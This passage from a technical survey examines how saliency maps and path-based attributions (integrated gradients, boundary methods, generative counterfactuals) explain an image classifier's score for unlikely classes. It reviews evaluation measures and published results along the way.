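| Everything removed | 0, 0, 0 | 33% | −0.7 |

Removing the fur lowers the "cat" logit as much as removing the ears does, but it raises the probability of "cat" because the "dog" logit falls further. Highlighting the fur would therefore improve a map's deletion score if the score were based on the logit, but worsen it if the score were based on the probability.

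In this example, every deletion curve for "cat" starts at 0.25% and ends at 33%, so the area under the curve mainly reflects when the evidence for "dog" disappears. A map that ranks the dog's head last gets a good score, which is justified if the map marks the head as evidence against "cat". But a map that ranked the background first for no good reason would score nearly as well. An unsigned map that ranked the head first because of its large effect would score badly.

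For an unlikely class, it makes more sense to remove the strongest evidence *against* the class first and measure how much its probability rises. Covering the dog's head raised "cat" from 0.25% to 35%, so a good map could score much higher than a random one. The comparison with a random map is necessary because removing almost any large part of a dog will weaken "dog".

Even a large rise may not be specific to the chosen class. Covering the head raised "cat" about 140-fold but "car" about 230-fold, so the head was even stronger evidence against "car". A test should therefore track the log-odds of "cat" against "dog", the predicted class, to see whether "cat" rises relative to the prediction, and against other classes that were not predicted, to see whether the rise is specific to "cat". Adding the same function to every logit does not change these log-odds.

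Log-odds can exaggerate changes that don't matter in practice. A rise in probability from one in ten billion to one in a hundred million counts about as much as a rise from 10% to 92%. Reporting how often the network predicts the chosen class would also help.

There are more general reasons to be careful with removal tests. Nielsen and colleagues describe a study by Tomsett and others that compared removing the most relevant pixels first with removing the least relevant first. On CIFAR-10, the results varied greatly between images and changed with the color of the replacement pixels. The two orders also agreed poorly about which explanation methods were best. Black patches can create sharp edges that themselves affect the network, and these side effects can more easily obscure the result when the class being explained has a small probability.

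### Contrastive measures

In November 2025, *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proposed four measures for different questions about a prediction. Three use groups of related classes, such as kinds of car, which the researchers took from WordNet, a database that organizes words by meaning. To compute each measure, they black out the top 10% of a map's pixels, then the top 20% and so on up to 90%, and take the area under the resulting curve.

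| Measure | Question | What should happen as the pixels disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Contrastivity Score (CCS) | Why class $B$ and not class $A$? | $A$ stays well ahead of $B$ |
| Class Group Contrastivity (CGC) | Why class $A$ and not others in its group? | $A$ falls and the others rise |
| Pointwise Group Score (PGS) | Why this group? | The classes in the group fall |
| Contrastive Group Score (CGS) | Why this group and not that one? | The first group falls and the second rises |

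If $p_A(x_\alpha)$ is the probability of $A$ after removing a share $\alpha$ of the pixels, the first measure is

$$\text{CCS} = \operatorname{AUC}_\alpha\big[\,p_A(x_\alpha) - p_B(x_\alpha)\,\big].$$

Elisha and colleagues designed their measure partly to replace CAUC, an older one that multiplies prediction scores. They object that CAUC penalizes even a good map when the contrast class starts with a low score.

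Taking a difference instead doesn't make the measure suitable for a distant class. $A$ is the class the network predicts, and if $B$ stays near zero throughout, the CCS is just the average probability of $A$. Any map that leaves out the evidence for $A$ will then score well. A map of "why cat and not dog" could score well by highlighting the grass behind the dog. The published experiments partly avoid this case, because $B$ is always the second-highest-scoring class from the same group as $A$.

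With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a contrastive version of Grad-CAM got a CCS of 22.6. Integrated Gradients got 13.5, and Iterated Integrated Attributions, which combines gradients from several layers, got 25.1. This last method also came first on the other three measures and for every network. Three of the four researchers had helped develop it, so an independent comparison would be useful.

They also found that PGS and CGS were higher than CCS and CGC, and concluded that groups are easier to explain than single classes. But the measures aren't on a common scale, because CCS includes the lead that $A$ had before any pixels were removed, while the others include only changes.

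PGS is an average over a group of at least five classes. Their probabilities add up to at most 100%, so the average can fall by at most 20 percentage points, but the reported PGS reaches 46. The researchers may have added the class probabilities instead of averaging them, or used a different scale. In either case, the higher scores are weak evidence that groups are easier to explain.

### How a test could vary the distance

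No published test seems to deliberately vary the distance between the input and the chosen class, although the literature on evaluating explanations is large and one may well exist. Random Logit often picks a distant class, since most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are very unlikely for any photograph, but it mixes all distances together. The CUB-200 reproduction separated photographs by the probability of the second class, but when that probability was below 10%, it reported results only for the first class. Laugel and colleagues' local fidelity measure can't be computed when the region around the input contains only one class.

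The closest existing test may be one in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020), which compares the maps for a network's most and least likely classes. According to the paper, a good method should give them a similarity near or below zero, although a low similarity doesn't prove that a method is good. For example, a contrastive method's map for a very unlikely class can be almost exactly the reverse of its map for the predicted class, which gives a similarity close to −1. The method would pass even if its maps for two unlikely classes, such as "cat" and "teapot", were almost identical. A better test would also compare the maps for unlikely classes with each other.

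*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) controls where the evidence is by placing generated features for two classes in one image. It then checks whether the attribution moves from one set of features to the other when the chosen class changes. The score is 1 if the method ignores the class and 0 if the attribution moves completely.

A test of distance could add a cat to the dog photograph and shrink it in steps until it disappears. The chosen class would stay the same while its evidence became weaker. At each step, researchers could measure several things:

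- how much of the positive attribution falls on the cat, as long as there is one
- how accurately the map predicts changes in the log-odds of "cat" after small edits
- how often larger edits based on the map make the network predict "cat", compared with random edits of the same size
- how similar the map is to maps for other absent classes, such as "teapot"

Researchers would need to plot these results against distance in input space as well as the probability of "cat". A targeted attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the "cat" class. Repeating the test on a robust network would show what happens when small changes can no longer reach that class. If the effects of small edits remained predictable while larger edits stopped producing "cat", the map would still describe the classifier near the photograph but would no longer show how to reach the class.

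## Explanations that follow a path to the class

An explanation can follow a path from the input to an example of the chosen class and record how the classifier's score changes along the way. For the dog photograph, the path might end at an image that the classifier labels "cat", so it must enter the region where the classifier predicts "cat". Gradients, LIME and occlusion measure the classifier's behavior around the dog photograph and may never reach that region.

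### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which averages the gradients at many points on a straight line between two inputs. If the line runs from $a$ to $b$ and $F$ is the score, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = (b_i - a_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(a + \alpha(b-a)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

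The integral is the score's average slope with respect to that feature along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 evenly spaced points.

The attributions add up to the change in score, $F(b) - F(a)$, a property called completeness. It holds because, at each point on the line, a feature's slope times its movement is its share of the change there, and the shares of all features over the whole line add up to the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the sum matches the change in score and to use more points if it doesn't.

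In the earlier example with two missing features, the score was $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$, and both the gradient and single changes at $(0,0)$ gave each feature an attribution of zero. Following the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ instead gives each feature 0.25, because the score stays at zero for the first three quarters of the line and then rises with a slope of 1 for each feature. The two attributions add up to 0.5, the score at $(1,1)$.

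A path also corrects the sign in the example of two classes on a line, where the gradient at 6 pointed away from the chosen class. Going from 6 to 0 raises the score $f$ by 1 in total, so the move gets an attribution of $+1$. However, the total doesn't show that the score falls on the way through the rival class, so it doesn't describe small steps from 6. Plotting the score along the path shows both the fall and the later rise.

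The choice of score affects which part of the path counts most. In the same example, the log-odds rise steadily from $-27$ to 9, but the probability rises from 5% to 95% between $x = 1.99$ and $x = 1.01$, so a sixth of the path accounts for 90% of the change. Integrating the probability's gradient therefore emphasizes the stretch around the boundary, and the sum that approximates the integral needs enough points there.

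Most applications of integrated gradients follow a path from a blank baseline, such as a black image, to the input. If the input is a photo of a dog, this works well for explaining "dog", because the score for that class rises along the path. For "cat", the probability may be near zero at both ends, so the attributions add up to almost zero. The images in between are darker versions of the dog, so the path gets no closer to a cat. A path for a distant class has to start or end at an example of that class.

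### Choosing the endpoint and the route

Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the features. In the example with two missing features, a path could move $x_1$ to 1 first and then $x_2$. The score doesn't change during the first step, so $x_2$ gets the whole 0.5. If $x_2$ moves first, $x_1$ gets it all. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.25, as the straight line does. This average is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing costs or gains.

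The straight line and the Shapley value, which averages over paths, can assign credit differently. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,3)$, the straight line gives all the credit to $x_1$, since $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike, but they call the preference between these two answers somewhat subjective.

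The endpoint can matter even more. The refused loan applicant from the earlier example could get approval by raising either savings or income. If the endpoint is an approved applicant with the same income but more savings, savings get all the credit. If it is one with the same savings but a higher income, income gets all of it. Both answers are correct, and each describes a different way to get a loan. (These attributions come from comparing scores before and after each change. Integrated gradients would give zero because the bank's decision jumps from refusal to approval, and completeness needs a score that changes continuously.)

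*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a baseline from the target class as one option for counterfactual attribution. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) counts dependence on the baseline among the method's most notable practical limitations.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, argue for keeping the path's endpoints close together. They use the example of a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. Integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ gives $(2.5, 3.5)$ at the input $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(10, 6)$ at $(4,4)$. Yang and colleagues consider these results misleading, since the same formula applies at both inputs and $x_1$ matters three times as much as $x_2$ in it. They choose their baselines from training images that give network outputs similar to the input's.

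That is a good argument if the user wants to know how the classifier treats inputs like this one. But the longer path also correctly shows how the score built up from $(0,0)$, where $x_2$ mattered more. For a distant class, short paths bring back the original difficulty, because they stay among inputs the classifier treats much like the dog.

Halfway along a straight line from a photograph of a dog to one of a cat, the image is a double exposure of both animals, and the network has probably never seen anything like it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the same point about lines from a black image, because they begin outside the data, where training doesn't constrain the gradients. To avoid double exposures, the path can stop at the nearest decision boundary, before the image has changed much, or a generative model can generate realistic images along the way.

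### Paths to the decision boundary

*Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration* (Pan, Li and Zhu, 2021) took the first approach. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), its method (AGI) picks a class other than the predicted one and runs a targeted attack toward it, summing the gradients at every step until the prediction changes. The path is therefore curved and ends at an adversarial example.

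In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) prove a bound that supports examining the gradient at the boundary. If the gradient changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance, the gradient at the input differs from the direction that crosses the nearest boundary by at most $\lambda$ times the distance to that boundary.

Wang and colleagues propose two methods. The boundary-based saliency map takes the gradient at the closest adversarial example instead of at the input. Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) integrates the gradient along the straight line from that example to the input, so it accounts for several nearby pieces of the boundary. Finding the closest adversarial example exactly is intractable for large networks, so they run several attacks and keep the closest result.

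The methods were tested on an ordinary network and a robust one, using 1,500 ImageNet photographs with boxes drawn around the objects. The table shows the share of the attribution that fell inside the box and the share of the attributions inside the box that were positive.

| Method | Inside the box, ordinary | Inside the box, robust | Positive, ordinary | Positive, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
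| BIG | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| AGI | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

BIG located objects best in the robust network, but in the ordinary one SmoothGrad did equally well without searching for a boundary. BIG's large advantage in positive attributions is harder to interpret. An attack tends to move each pixel in the direction that weakens the predicted class, so on the path back to the input, the product of movement and slope is likely to be positive anywhere in the image. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the choice of reference point explains part of this advantage.

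BIG does solve one problem, because it doesn't require the user to choose a baseline color. Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference from the baseline, so it gives little weight to a black dog when the baseline is black, or to a white dog when it is white.

These experiments explain the predicted class, and BIG can use an adversarial example from any other class. To explain "cat", the attack would have to target "cat", as AGI's attack can. Even then, the endpoint for an ordinary network would be the dog photograph plus faint noise. Integrated gradients gives zero to every pixel that doesn't change, so the map would show which parts of the noise mattered.

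Sundararajan and colleagues had warned against such endpoints because the attributions can include artifacts of the attack. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) defends such endpoints on the grounds that, if the baseline always changes the model's output, attribution amounts to finding the features that change the decision. This is true of the classifier, since the noise does produce the prediction "cat", but it doesn't help a user who wants to know which features of a cat the dog lacks.

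A path that stops at the boundary can also end too early. In the example with the two missing features, the nearest boundary point is $(0.75, 0.75)$. The score stays at zero until that point and rises only beyond it, so integrated gradients would give both features zero.

### Generating an example of the class

Counterfactual generation uses a generative model to alter the input until the classifier assigns it to the chosen class. The generative model has learned what real images look like, so the altered image should be realistic rather than noisy. The explanation is the difference between the original image and the altered one.

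*xGEMs* (2018) follows a path from one handwritten digit to another. Its generator turns a code of 100 numbers into an image, and the method changes the code gradually until the classifier predicts the target digit. When the method turned a 5 into a 7, the classifier's prediction changed from 5 to 8 before it changed to 7, even though the images in between already looked like a 7 to people. Comparing only the first and last images would have missed the classifier's bias toward 8.

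In 2019, Singla and colleagues trained a generator to produce a series of such images, a method they called explanation by progressive exaggeration. As *DISSECT* (2021) describes it, the generator receives an image and the score that the altered version should get. During training, a discriminator penalizes images that look fake, and another term penalizes any difference between the requested score and the classifier's score. Two further terms require the generator to reproduce the original image when no change is requested and to recover it from the altered image when the change is reversed. A user can then request rising scores for "cat" and see what the generator changes at each level.

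Generated images can also serve as baselines for integrated gradients. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) considers a medical image and a perfect counterfactual, which differs from it only where there is disease, so all other pixels get zero attribution. Real generators are imperfect, but the paper also proves an upper bound on the error that shrinks as the baseline gets closer to the perfect counterfactual. This doesn't guarantee a smaller error in any given case.

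The path can also run through the generator's codes, so that every image on it looks realistic. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes one such method, Latent Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each pixel's total change by its average gradient along the path. On a straight line between the images, this is the usual integrated gradients formula. But a path through the codes is generally curved in pixel space, so the attributions may not add up to the change in score. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel's movement at each step would restore completeness.

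### Class association embedding

In *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) make the most direct case for following a generated path. They argue that local methods can fail because a classifier's score can have many peaks and valleys. The gradient gives the direction in which the score changes fastest near the input, but that direction may not lead to another class. Methods that improve the score step by step can get stuck at a local peak. Methods that search for a change of class without an overview of the data may end up at a needlessly distant point and highlight irrelevant features.

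The paper's first figure illustrates this with arrows on a contour map, but it is a drawing, not based on measurements of a classifier. The example with two classes on a line has this kind of trap, so traps can occur, but neither example shows how common they are in image networks.

Their method splits every image into two codes. The class-associated code has eight numbers and should contain what distinguishes the classes. The individual code has about a million numbers and should contain everything else, such as the outline of a face or the shape of a skull. A decoder turns any pair of codes back into an image.

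To train the model, Xie and colleagues take two images from different classes, swap their class-associated codes and decode the results. The new images should look real and belong to the swapped classes. If the individual code still contains information about the old class, the new image shows features of both classes, and a discriminator is more likely to classify it as fake. Training on many pairs therefore moves the class features into the small class-associated code. The model also swaps the codes back and must reconstruct the original images.

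To explain an image, the method draws a line from its class-associated code to a code of the other class. It combines points on this line with the image's own individual code and decodes them into a series of images, stopping when the classifier's prediction changes. If $D_t$ is the difference between two successive images and $p_t$ is the classifier's probability at step $t$, the saliency map is proportional to

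$$\sum_t (p_{t+1} - p_t)\, D_t .$$

In many cases, Xie and colleagues simply subtract the original image from the last one.

They tested the method on retinal scans, two collections of brain scans, chest X-rays and photographs of faces, with a separate ResNet-50 classifier for each. They covered the most important pixels with small patches of random values and measured how much the probability of the true class fell on average. In the table, the gradient methods are Grad-CAM and three versions of FullGrad, and the other generative methods are StyLEx, LAGAN and ICAM-reg.

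| Dataset | LIME | Best gradient method | Best other generative method | Class association embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.513 | 0.365 | 0.500 | 0.571 |
| Brain tumors 1 | 0.046 | 0.092 | 0.105 | 0.116 |
| Brain tumors 2 | 0.387 | 0.466 | 0.584 | 0.605 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.695 | 0.782 | 0.912 | 0.917 |
| Faces | 0.261 | 0.139 | 0.274 | 0.293 |

Class association embedding came first on every dataset. Its lead over LIME and the gradient methods was often large, but on four of the five datasets it beat the best other generative method by only 0.005 to 0.021. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from using a generator rather than from this particular design. The published averages have no error bars, so the smallest leads may not be reliable.

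The test also concerns evidence for the true class, so it doesn't show directly whether the maps explain the class at the end of the path. Another experiment by Xie and colleagues is more relevant because it tests whether the generated images reach that class. When they swapped class-associated codes between test images, the classifier assigned between 88.8% and 98.5% of the new images to the intended class, depending on the dataset. For ICAM-reg, the most similar earlier method, the range was 15.7% to 82.2%.

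The evidence for traps is weaker. In one retinal scan, LIME highlighted both the lesion and an area outside the tissue. Covering the outside area lowered the classifier's probability a little, while covering the lesion changed the prediction. Xie and colleagues present the outside area as a trap. But the area did have some effect, so the map arguably gave too much weight to a minor feature. A direct test would measure how often the gradient points away from the nearest known example of the other class, and whether local methods score worst on those images.

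All five tasks also suit the method because the images within each dataset share the same layout. Unlike a dog and a cat, which differ almost everywhere, a healthy retina and a diseased one differ mainly in the lesion, so a small class-associated code can describe the difference.

### Changing one property or one part at a time

A path can also change a single property instead of the class. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, use an image-editing model that follows text instructions, such as an instruction to darken an animal's fur. Turning up the strength of the instruction in steps produces a series of images. They run the classifier on each one and average the absolute slope of its output:

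$$\frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \big|\nabla_x F(I_x)\big|,$$

where $X$ is the set of strengths and $I_x$ is the image edited at strength $x$. A result of 0.01 means that the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. To check that the result isn't noise, they shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and compare.

One experiment compared three classifiers of cats and dogs, one trained on ordinary data, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. Gradually darkening the fur of a light dog changed the predictions of both biased classifiers but not the unbiased one. For the classifier trained on dark cats, the path from "dog" to "cat" required only darker fur, and the animal at the end was still a dog. When the fur of all the dark cats in the test set was lightened, the average slope was 0.0047 for the classifier trained on dark cats, 0.0031 for the one trained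 on dark dogs and 0.0015 for the unbiased one.

The slope measures how strongly a property affects the output, but not whether it moves the image toward a class, because taking the absolute value removes the direction. The full curve shows the direction and any point where it reverses. Penzel and Denzler describe an age classifier that might predict a higher age as brown hair turns gray, then a lower one as it turns white, because some young people bleach their hair. The main restriction is that the user has to think of the property first.

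Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability*, explain misclassified images without a generator. They use feature maps from the network's last convolutional layer, both for the misclassified image and for 20 correctly classified images. At each step, they find the position in the misclassified image that contributes most to the network's output and replace its features with similar ones from the correctly classified images, choosing replacements that favor the correct class. They repeat this until the prediction is correct or they reach 100 steps. In one example, the network had mistaken a cactus wren for a roadrunner. The explanation attributed the mistake to the head and identified the feet as evidence for a wren.

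They tested the method with two networks on collections of bird and dog photographs. Among 13 methods, it had the best insertion score in three of the four combinations of network and collection, and the best deletion score in two. It came first in all four on a third measure, which they designed to reward small maps that affect the class strongly. The classes were different kinds of birds or dogs, so most features had a natural replacement, such as one bird's foot for another's. Because the replacement takes place inside the network, there is no altered photograph to inspect, and the mixed features may not correspond to any possible image.

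### Does the path explain the classifier?

A generator can add features that don't affect the classifier's output. If most cat photographs in its training data were taken indoors, it might turn the grass behind the dog into a carpet. The difference between the images would then highlight the background, even if the classifier's output depended only on the animal. The weighting in class association embedding doesn't fully prevent this. It multiplies the whole difference at each step by that step's change in probability, so a carpet that appears at the same step as a cat's ears gets the same weight as the ears.

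Scoring every step with the classifier shows when the prediction changes but not which of several simultaneous changes caused it. Integrated gradients can help separate their effects. If the generator changes the two missing features and a third that doesn't affect the score, the difference map marks all three equally, whereas integrated gradients assigns them 0.25, 0.25 and 0. Reversing one change at a time and rerunning the classifier is another check, and it works even for classifiers without gradients.

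*Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) trains a generator so that one group of factors has a large effect on the classifier's output and a second group describes the rest of the image. If training separates the two groups well, changing only the first should keep most irrelevant details as they were.

*Attri-Net* (Sun, Woerner and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by making the generated difference part of the classifier. For each disease, a network produces the change that would make a chest X-ray look free of it, and a simple linear model makes the diagnosis from that change alone, so the explanation can't contain evidence the classifier never received. However, the method requires a new classifier, so it can't explain an existing one. Because the generated change removes the disease, it is close to zero for an X-ray without the disease and doesn't show what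 the disease would have looked like.

Sun and colleagues also penalize the size of the change. They double the penalty for X-rays without the disease, which should need hardly any change. But the smallest change that produces "cat" in an ordinary network is adversarial noise, so a strong penalty could push the result back toward noise, while a strong requirement that the image look real pushes it toward replacing more of the dog. The explanation therefore depends on how training balances the two, and a user who sees only the final map can't tell which had priority.

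*DISSECT* objects that progressive exaggeration finds only one path that changes the classifier's output, while a classifier trained on realistic data probably has several, and argues for revealing more of them. For "cat", one path might darken the fur and another might shorten the muzzle. If several paths shorten the muzzle, a user can be more confident that it matters than if only one does.

The hardest problem for these explanations is a class that is far from the input. Turning a dog into a teapot means replacing the whole dog, so the difference map is roughly the outline of the dog plus the outline of the teapot. This map is accurate but shows little more than that the photograph contains a dog and no teapot. The path can still be informative if the explanation reports where the prediction changes. If the prediction goes from "dog" to "fox" to "cat", the first part of the path shows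 what separates the photograph from "fox", and the second part shows what separates a fox from a cat. If the prediction doesn't change until the generator has replaced the entire animal, then probably no single part of the dog kept the classifier from predicting "cat", and a heatmap that singled out a few pixels would be misleading.
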